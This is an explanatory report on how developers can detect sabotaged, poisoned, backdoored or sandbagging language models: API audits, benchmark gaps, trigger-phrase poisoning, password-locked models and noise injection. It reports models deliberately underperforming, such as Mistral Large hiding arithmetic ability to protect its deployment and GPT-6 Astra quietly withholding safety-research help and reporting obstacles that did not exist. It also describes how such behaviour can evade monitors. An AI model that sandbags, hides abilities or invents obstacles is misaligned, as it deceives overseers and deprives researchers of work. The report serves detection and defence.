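With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written.) In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta released.

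A difference isn't necessarily a loss of capability, though. On a programming test, the size of the difference between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the same method flagged one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the method flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

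Their own test sends each question to the service once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the trusted copy, then rank the service's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many questions the ranks should be evenly spread. The questions look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to spot the audit and send it to a better model.

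Zhu and colleagues considered a provider that secretly sends some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged their test's detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the test detected 4-bit compressed versions 39–64% of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5–13% of the time, and false alarms alone would produce 5%. The test also requires a copy of the weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, but a developer could use the test to check its own serving system.

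### Watching for changes every hour

Regular checks have to be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. They tested it on 290 altered versions of five small models, some altered by only one step of fine-tuning. The detection score below is the chance that an altered model looks more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

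| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the changes were real or whether any made a model worse.

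Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, supplied these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most probable token, so its first token is normally the same every time. But for some inputs two tokens are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change to the weights can change which one the model picks. The method sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If one of these inputs later gives a different mix of tokens, the model has probably changed. For most services, finding suitable inputs takes fewer than 1,500 requests, and the checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the answers.

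These methods suit a change to the weights, which affects every request. They would have been much less useful for detecting Anthropic's faults. When 0.8% of requests went to a bad server, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached one about once every five days. The 2026 problems weren't in the API, so an API monitor couldn't have detected them.

A test can also miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that the GPT-5 sold by one of them gave answers statistically different from the official model's. But it warns that passing such a test doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

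### Independent trackers

Some outsiders measure whether a model is getting worse. MarginLab started a daily test of Claude Code after the 2025 faults, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The test uses the latest public release of Claude Code, so it can detect changes to the product itself, which a monitor of the API cannot.

Marginlab's Claude Code tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change in the score is statistically significant only if it reaches about 13.8 points over one day, 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks), or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). Running more tasks a day would make smaller changes detectable, but the tracker's developer estimated that even 50 would cost $100–150 a day at API prices, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead.

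Anthropic's word limit was in place for four days, or 200 of these tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be about 7 points, so if the 3% drop means 3 points, the tracker would almost certainly have missed it. Averaged over a four-week period that included those days, the drop would have been about 0.4 points. The tracker would probably have detected the same drop if it had lasted all four weeks, so a tracker like this is better at catching lasting losses than brief ones.

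AI Stupid Level, another independent tracker, tests 28 models every four hours. It keeps its tasks private because, it says, when the tasks were public, AI companies optimised their models for them. In September 2026 it retracted 492 reports of changes in models after finding a fault in its measurements. It now records which version of the tests produced each score, so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

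## Which kinds of degradation do benchmarks miss?

Benchmarks are most likely to miss damage to something that users need more often than the benchmark tests it. The damage might affect a single subject, appear only after certain words, or make answers worse for some users than for others. A benchmark also misses faults that its grader can't recognise, and an insider could tamper with the test. Banerjee concedes in a footnote that some attacks could hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores. There is experimental evidence for several of these gaps, although many of the experiments planted unwanted behaviour rather than trying to reduce ability.

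### What users lose and what the score shows

Suppose a developer sorts all requests into kinds of task. For each kind k, let d_k be the number of points by which accuracy falls, u_k its share of real use and b_k its share of the benchmark's items. Then

loss to users = Σ u_k × d_k

fall in score = Σ b_k × d_k

The drop in a benchmark score is guaranteed to match the drop in performance that users see only if the benchmark tests each kind of task as often as users need it, or if the damage is the same across all kinds of task.

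If accuracy in one field falls by 50 points, and that field makes up 2% of use but 0.2% of test items, average accuracy for users falls by 1 point while the benchmark score falls by 0.1. If the damaged and undamaged versions gave different results on 5% of items, a paired test would need about 390,000 items to detect that 0.1-point drop reliably. This example and the other rows of the table are invented.

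| Damage | Points lost | Share of use | Share of test items | Loss to users | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neglected field | 50 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Failure after a phrase that no test contains | 80 | 1% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slight loss on everything | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A skill that tests overemphasise | 10 | 1% | 20% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The last row is a reminder that a benchmark can also exaggerate a loss.

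Counting requests treats all errors as equally harmful, but a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a weak joke. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of use. Even complete failure on those requests would have lowered the average success rate by at most 0.03 percentage points, but the failures would have affected almost entirely people working on AI. A developer may therefore want to weight tasks by the harm an error would do as well as by how common they are.

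### Damage to one subject

In January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on how false medical text affects language models. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, using AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, but the most popular open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from a finding of this kind that benchmark scores alone can't be the main safety signal.

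That dose is far smaller than the amount of junk that models tolerated in other pre-training experiments, but a narrow subject has fewer accurate documents to outweigh the false statements.

Benchmarks may sometimes reveal degradation that researchers overlook. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on patients' notes paired with harmful advice. A version trained to discourage vaccination recommended a vaccine in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% for a clean version trained on good advice. The anti-vaccine version also scored 3.7 points lower than its clean counterpart on MedMCQA, a gap of 3.7 standard errors. A version trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 6.5 points lower than its clean counterpart on PubMedQA, a gap of about three standard errors. Yang and colleagues nonetheless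 describe the poisoned and clean versions' scores on these and a third medical benchmark as similar. Only the version trained to order unnecessary tests did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three.

A developer with a clean reference model might therefore have suspected two of the three poisoned versions. The evidence is weak, because two clean fine-tuning runs can also differ from each other, and the published standard errors don't include that variation. Yang and colleagues trained these versions entirely on poisoned examples, and a smaller share of poisoned examples would probably have changed the scores less.

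Someone with access to the weights could do similar damage without altering the data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how changing 1.1% of a model's weights inserted false biomedical facts while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

Developers can look for this kind of damage by reporting scores by subject. About a dozen questions per version would usually reveal a fall from 80% to 30% in one field. But the developer doesn't know in advance which field to watch. To test 100 fields for a fall that large, with no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm, it would need about 28 questions in each, or 2,800 in all. That is feasible, but detecting a 10-point fall in any one of the fields would take about 690 questions per field, or 69,000 in all. Subject scores can also miss narrower damage, since a model that gave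 bad advice only about vaccines might still do well on "medicine".

Another option is to check the model's answers while it is in use. Oermann's team built a program that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Someone would have to build and maintain such a database for each subject.

### Damage to one kind of task

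In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) confined an unwanted behaviour to one kind of task without using a trigger phrase. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were poems that included content chosen by the attacker, such as a year or a country's name. Under the settings that worked best for each model, 11 of the 12 put the chosen content into more than 70% of new poems. Across all settings, it appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

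The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' scores by 1.0 point on average and by at most 3.4. Some of this difference probably came from the fine-tuning itself, because Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the originals, which had not been fine-tuned on these examples.

Mentioning Guatemala in a poem doesn't make a model less capable, so the experiment shows only that a change can stay within one kind of task. If ten examples could teach a model to write careless summaries, the same benchmarks would probably miss that too, because they consist of multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that the attack got weaker as the answers got longer. Average success fell from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000, so long pieces of work may be harder to poison in this way.

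A developer can avoid the mismatch by drawing its test from real requests, which makes b_k roughly equal to u_k. The main drawbacks are privacy and grading. Users may not want anyone to read their requests, and Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation of the 2025 faults. Real requests also come without an answer key, so someone has to judge each reply.

A random sample of requests also contains few examples of rare tasks. To collect a dozen requests from a field that makes up 0.2% of use, the developer would need to sample about 6,000. Sampling the same number from every kind of task would take fewer requests. The developer could then report each result separately and weight it by that task's share of use, u_k, to estimate what users have lost overall.

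### Failures that need a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the experiment that produced the figure of 250 documents cited by Banerjee and Aarne. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

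The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, yet the attack worked about as well.

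If a model fails only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, a benchmark without that phrase won't detect the failure, however severe it is. Users who never type the phrase are also unaffected, so, as Banerjee points out, an obscure trigger is easier to hide but affects fewer people. To damage a model for many people, an attacker would need a phrase that is common in real use but absent from tests.

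*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks triggered by the phrase "What do you think?" at the end of a request. People often write this, but benchmark questions rarely include it. One attack alters preference data so that the phrase makes a model less helpful or truthful, or worse at following instructions. In another, the phrase makes the model mention a chosen name or topic. Most of the 22 models tested with this second attack stayed within 2% of a clean model when the phrase was absent. The attack's average success rate ranged from less than 1% in one model to 82% in another.

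A test sampled from real use would help detect common triggers. If 1% of requests contain the trigger phrase, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including it, and a gibberish response would be hard to overlook. If only one request in a million contains it, the chance is 0.05%. A milder failure would also take more than one example to recognise.

It is unclear how well these results apply to released models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch is small by current standards. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect, and a company's post-training might do the same.

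### Quality that depends on who is asking

Most benchmarks present each question in one neutral setting, so they can't show whether a model does worse work for some people than for others. The American security company CrowdStrike looked for such a difference in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of its instructions. Most versions added a detail irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a bank or for a company based in Taiwan. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. It rated 19% of the answers vulnerable when no detail was added, and 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of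 Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which made its code worse as a side effect. If so, some users would be getting a worse model even though nobody had sabotaged it.

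Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one specific scenario. A rough calculation supports his concern. If each rate comes from 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), the gap between 19% and 27.2% is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant if it were the only comparison, but in 120 comparisons, three or four gaps at least that large would appear by chance. CrowdStrike says that several triggers had statistically significant effects but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number it tried. But every version used the same tasks, so a paired analysis might give stronger evidence.

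CrowdStrike's figures had also changed since September 2025, when it found flaws in 23% of standard answers and in more than 42% of answers for projects linked to the Islamic State, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that the model refused 61% of requests for that group. Many models might respond this way to requests for a terrorist organisation, so this large effect may have little to do with Chinese politics.

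*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt to repeat the result. The first test used two of the triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. But with 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. A second test, with 282 tasks and an automatic code checker, also found no noticeable difference, which is somewhat better evidence. gersonkroiz warns that the methods may be at fault. In one test, the AI judge rated 85% of ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate.

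Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, ran 5,355 tests on seven models, using neutral requests and requests from eight industries, including banking and nuclear power. Automatic tools flagged 14.0% of the programs written for neutral requests and 11.4% of those written for industry requests, a difference that could easily be chance. No industry stood out. This suggests that naming an industry usually makes little difference. It doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding, because the study didn't test political triggers. The effect CrowdStrike reported is plausible but unconfirmed.

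Testing varied contexts is expensive because each new context requires running the whole test again. Running fifty tasks five times each would normally produce 250 answers, but CrowdStrike's design produced 30,250 for each model. A company can save money by testing only the settings where its customers will use the model, which is close to what CrowdStrike advises.

### Work that is hard to grade

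A drop in quality affects the score only if the grader can recognise worse work. Suppose a grader marks a share e of answers wrongly, at random and equally often in each direction. Then

measured fall = (1 − 2e) × true fall

CrowdStrike's AI judge was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated. At that accuracy, a grader would measure a 10-point fall as 8.2 points. If the grader were right only 70% of the time, it would measure the same fall as 4 points, and the developer would need about six times as many items to detect it as with a perfect grader.

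Real grading errors follow patterns, which can make the problem worse. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran manually checked 90 programs from categories in which their automatic tools had found no flaws. They judged 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that should have prevented cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a website visitor's browser. If sabotage made a model leave programs open to this attack every time, these tools would probably give it the same score as before. Human review caught flaws the tools missed, but it was slow, and the two reviewers initially disagreed about 15 of the 90 programs.

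In medicine, experts also have to help write the test. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes 260 items for measuring false medical answers, drawn from expert-vetted sources. A physician refined and filtered 131 of the prompts, all of which made the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce false information. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they couldn't show that sabotage had made either model worse, because both already failed all of them.

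Research judgement is harder still to grade. A damaged model might suggest experiments that are technically sound but not worth doing, or abandon a good idea too early. There is no answer key, and it may take months to learn which idea was better. The developer could show experts pairs of proposals, one from an earlier version of the model and one from the current version, without saying which is which. If the experts preferred the earlier version's proposal 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference. At an hour each, these would take one expert nearly five weeks of full-time work. If the experts preferred it only 55% of the time, the developer would need about 780 comparisons. The experts might also be choosing the better-written proposal over the better idea.

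### Tampering with the test

An insider who had damaged a model could try to keep its score from falling. Editing the results or the answer key is the crudest way, and a record of both that nobody can overwrite should reveal it. Leaked test questions are harder to notice. Suppose sabotage cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, but the model has memorised the answers to a third of the questions. Its score would be

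⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 70% = 80%

so the leak would hide the damage completely.

Private test questions are less likely to leak because few people see them. But private tests cost more, since someone has to keep writing new questions, and outsiders can't check the questions' quality. Each run also exposes the questions to whoever controls the machines. If a model does much better on old public questions than on new private ones, and a clean reference model scores equally well on both, the public questions have probably leaked.

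Even a fair test is misleading if the company releases a different model from the one tested. An attacker can cause this by swapping the models, but it can also happen without an attacker, as when METR evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2. Checksums would reveal a swap, and the company should tell outside evaluators which version they have.

A developer can also check a test by occasionally submitting a model it knows to be worse, such as a heavily compressed copy, under the name of an ordinary new version. If the score doesn't fall, the test is either insensitive or compromised. The check takes one extra run, and only a few people need to know about it.

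Independent evaluators offer more protection because the company's staff control neither the questions nor the grading. NIST (2025) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that went beyond standard capability benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. A developer might not publish such a result about itself. However, the test measured safeguards, not ability, and NIST is an American government agency with its own interest in how Chinese models compare.

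A company that uses outside evaluators before release has to give them access to the model and time to test it, and each additional person with access is a security risk. If the evaluators can only send questions to the company's servers, they have to trust that the answers come from the model the public will get. They can check this after release by repeating some of the questions through ordinary customer accounts.

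## Has a low-scoring model lost an ability or is it withholding it?

Even on a sound test, a sandbagging model and a damaged one can get the same low score, but they call for different responses. If the ability is gone, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the model still has the ability, it may reappear without warning, and the developer needs to find out why it is not showing. The cause could be a hidden trigger, a side effect of training, or a goal that the model serves by scoring badly.

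The three main ways to bring out a withheld ability are better prompts, training on a few correct answers, and small random changes to the weights. Training has worked best so far, but all three have also raised the scores of models that had no withheld ability.

### Models built to hide an ability

To check whether these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built some by training a strong model on two kinds of example:

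- a prompt without a password, followed by a weak model's answer
- the same kind of prompt with the password, followed by a strong model's answer

A model can learn to answer like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. One coding model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it show that ability. A reasonable prompt can include an instruction to translate like a professional, for example, but it can't supply the ability itself by including a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a developer can prove that a model has an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that makes the model show it. Proving that the ability is lost is much harder, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

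*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic used password-locked models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two that were, Cedar and Oak, each had 70 billion weights. Cedar imitated a model with 8 billion weights on many kinds of task, while Oak held back only on cybersecurity puzzles that it worked on with software tools.

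The other three models were not withholding abilities. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and measuring internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, wrongly clearing Cedar and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, whereas tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, which probably made the blue team sound surer than it was.

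The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern associated with deception in a model's internal activity. The blue team's probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

### Better prompts

A new prompt can bring back only an ability that the model still has, so the blue team tried adding worked examples to the prompt and tried sixteen other sets of instructions. Some of these, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model.

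The results were misleading because many prompts raised the honest models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Cedar improved less than Yew. Oak gained 8 points on the cybersecurity puzzles, which correctly suggested that it was sandbagging there, but the blue team also had many false leads that looked just as convincing.

Trying many prompts and keeping the best result also exaggerates the gain. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of 17 prompts, and its score on 100 questions varies independently from one prompt to the next. The best of the 17 scores would be about 9 points too high on average. A developer can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on half the questions and measuring the gain on the other half.

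### A few correct examples

Training a model on one correct answer usually can't teach it much, so a large rise in its score afterward suggests that it already had the ability. A lost ability should take far more training to restore.

In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one subset of problems also recovered performance on others.

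When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, though it still outperformed the weaker model. If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning often works instead.

*Sandbagging Threatens AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a model trained to sandbag recovered 85–94% of its performance after learning from weaker models' answers. These figures come from a second-hand summary, so they are less reliable than the others here.

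In the auditing game, training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models and convinced the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's cybersecurity puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was withholding.

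Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the honest 8-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one example. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the moves it had seen.

The examples may also have to come from the task on which the model is holding back. Training Oak on other tasks hardly changed its score on the cybersecurity puzzles, although training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points. For instance, a tester would need good examples of AI research to learn whether the AI research ability that Anthropic trained out of Fable 5.2 is gone or only suppressed.

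A company investigating its own model has an advantage that the blue team lacked, because it can usually give the same training to an earlier version and compare the two gains:

extra recovery = gain of the suspect version − gain of the earlier version

Suppose the earlier version scores 80% and the suspect version scores 70%. If one example raises the earlier version to 81% and the suspect version to 80%, the suspect version has gained 9 points more and was probably withholding most of what it seemed to have lost. If both gain only one point, the ability is more likely to be gone. By this standard, the Llama model that Xing and colleagues trained on junk posts had probably lost ability, since fine-tuning hardly restored its science score.

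Quick recovery doesn't show that the model had a motive, because a model that has only picked up a bad answer format may also improve after one example.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to the weights, or noise, normally make a model worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise might sometimes damage whatever makes a model hold back before it damages the ability itself, which would raise the model's score. Noise would not raise the score in this way if the model had lost the ability.

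They tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of sandbagging, because the best of so many scores is partly luck. The average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models.

The largest ratios exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. Most of the sandbagging models were following an instruction to answer wrongly. The ratio of 10.3 came from multiple-choice science questions, and since no score can exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so noise that only made the model ignore the instruction and guess would have raised its score at least two and a half times. Maths problems with open answers are a better test, because guessing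 hardly helps. Two models with the same kind of instruction had ratios of about 1.8 on those problems.

Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large, an open-weight model, without instructing it to do badly. The model came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 maths problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the note in their reasoning. This is the most realistic evidence for the method, but it comes from one model on 30 problems.

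Noise worked much less well on Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Both figures fall within the range Tice and colleagues had measured for honest models. The reason is unclear, since noise had raised the scores of two earlier password-locked models threefold and fivefold. Tice and colleagues had warned that difficult skills might be more fragile, in which case noise could destroy them before revealing them.

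### The missing test of real damage

None of these experiments shows how well the methods recognise a model that someone has sabotaged. Taylor and colleagues didn't allow any honest model to score more than five points below its original model on the game's tasks, because they had no reliable way to check whether a worse model had lost an ability or was hiding it.

Yew most resembled a sabotaged model, because it lacked the abilities that its size suggested. For this reason, the blue team wrongly put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. The team never had time to train Yew on a correct example, which Taylor and colleagues think would have reduced its suspicion. A developer who expects a new model to be good could make the same mistake and suspect sandbagging when the model has simply been damaged.

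### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September, did less work when a task looked like safety research. thezvi quotes OpenAI's post at length. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August. Researchers complained that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One of them had made no progress for days on an evaluation of model sabotage, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model.

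OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair used technically identical code, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden list of things a good solution should include. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing.

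The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so the safety versions are unlikely to have been harder or less clear. Astra also can't have lost the ability to do the extra work, since it did better on the same code under the other framing.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what explained the gap:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
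| Also those in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore seems closely connected with the gap, but the last row doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Removing so many runs breaks up the matched pairs, and the tasks that raised doubts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

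### Why did Astra do less?

The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote, "We don't have evidence that the underperformance was strategic". He suggested that Astra treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Safety research often involves tasks that models learn to avoid, such as writing attacks to test defences. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which also fits this explanation.

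Williams had sounded more alarmed in September, when Transformer quoted him as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. The two statements are compatible, because the model can do less work than it is able to, and conceal this, without planning to obstruct safety research.

Training may have rewarded the behaviour by accident. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In one test, an automatic grader gave higher marks for secretly reducing help than for refusing openly or doing the whole task. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the gap. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the grader, but a saboteur who did could produce much the same result.

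OpenAI also suspected a supervised fine-tuning dataset that made a model more likely to invent permission limits. When its researchers subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished Astra model, Astra did more of the safety work and the gap disappeared. This is further evidence that Astra still had the ability. It doesn't identify the cause, because the subtraction isn't a normal training step and other experiments didn't show that the dataset alone explained the problem.

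OpenAI searched a large number of Astra's reasoning records and found no sign that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. This is only weak evidence against a hidden motive, because the search could have missed one that Astra didn't write down. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to hide such behaviour, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

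Secretly holding back does harm even if the cause is caution, because a researcher who doesn't know that the model has held back may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who objects that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

The problem may persist in OpenAI's next models. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

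### One task, two framings

A single average would have hidden Astra's behaviour. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks looked like safety research and Astra completed 16% of the items on all the others, its overall score would be 15.7%. The loss of 0.3 points would be very hard to distinguish from chance. With matched tasks, the developer calculates

framing gap = average of (score under framing A − score under framing B), over all pairs

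As in other paired comparisons, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Running the same pairs on an earlier model shows whether the gap is new.

Records of ordinary use are less convincing because the tasks aren't matched. When OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. But safety requests may include more work that looks dangerous. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the risks of advanced AI, complained that Astra put subtle mistakes into his videos for the institute but not into his videos for a youth arts charity. The two kinds of video may differ in difficulty, and he already disliked OpenAI.

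If a model has lost an ability altogether, it will do equally badly under both framings and the framing gap will be zero, so the developer still needs to compare its scores with those of an earlier version. The developer also has to guess which framings matter. At OpenAI, complaints from researchers suggested one. A developer who tried many framings without such a lead would risk more false alarms, and should repeat any apparent gap on new tasks before believing it.

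## Is sabotage easier to catch than subversion?

Broad sabotage is probably easier to catch than subversion. If a model gets noticeably worse at most of its work, tests and unhappy users should reveal it, but a model with a backdoor or a secret loyalty can score as well as before. The difference is much smaller when a saboteur degrades the model's performance on only one subject or one kind of task. Even a developer who notices the damage quickly may never learn who caused it.

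### How strong is the claim?

Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage "relatively straightforward to detect" through performance monitoring and benchmarks. In a shorter post, Banerjee calls it only "somewhat easier to detect", and concedes that some attacks won't lower benchmark scores and that the cause of a drop may be hard to find. The weaker wording is easier to defend. Neither claim is based on an experiment in which someone secretly degraded a model and its developer tried to detect it.

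NIST (2025) seems to agree in its guide to attacks on AI systems. It says that availability poisoning, which degrades a whole model, is "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics", because it causes a large drop in the scores of a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. This is little evidence about whether monitoring would catch a chatbot that has become slightly worse. NIST adds that developers may prefer to prevent such attacks during training, because detecting them in testing or after release may be too late.

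Banerjee and Aarne don't consider all subversion hard to detect, since a systematic political bias, like broad sabotage, has no trigger that keeps it hidden. Ease of detection seems to depend mostly on how often the change shows in ordinary use, and sabotage usually has to show more often than subversion to be worth the attacker's trouble.

### Why sabotage should be easier to notice

The argument has three steps:

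1. A saboteur who wants to harm most users has to make the model worse at things they often do, so the damage must appear in ordinary performance.
2. Developers already measure ordinary performance, and they lose money when it falls.
3. A subverted model can do ordinary work as well as before and misbehave only in rare conditions, so its scores needn't change.

The first step is close to true by definition if the sabotage is broad. The second is a good reason to expect developers to have the right measurements, though Banerjee suspects that some skip the checks. The second step is also weaker for small losses, since few customers would leave over a model that is one point worse.

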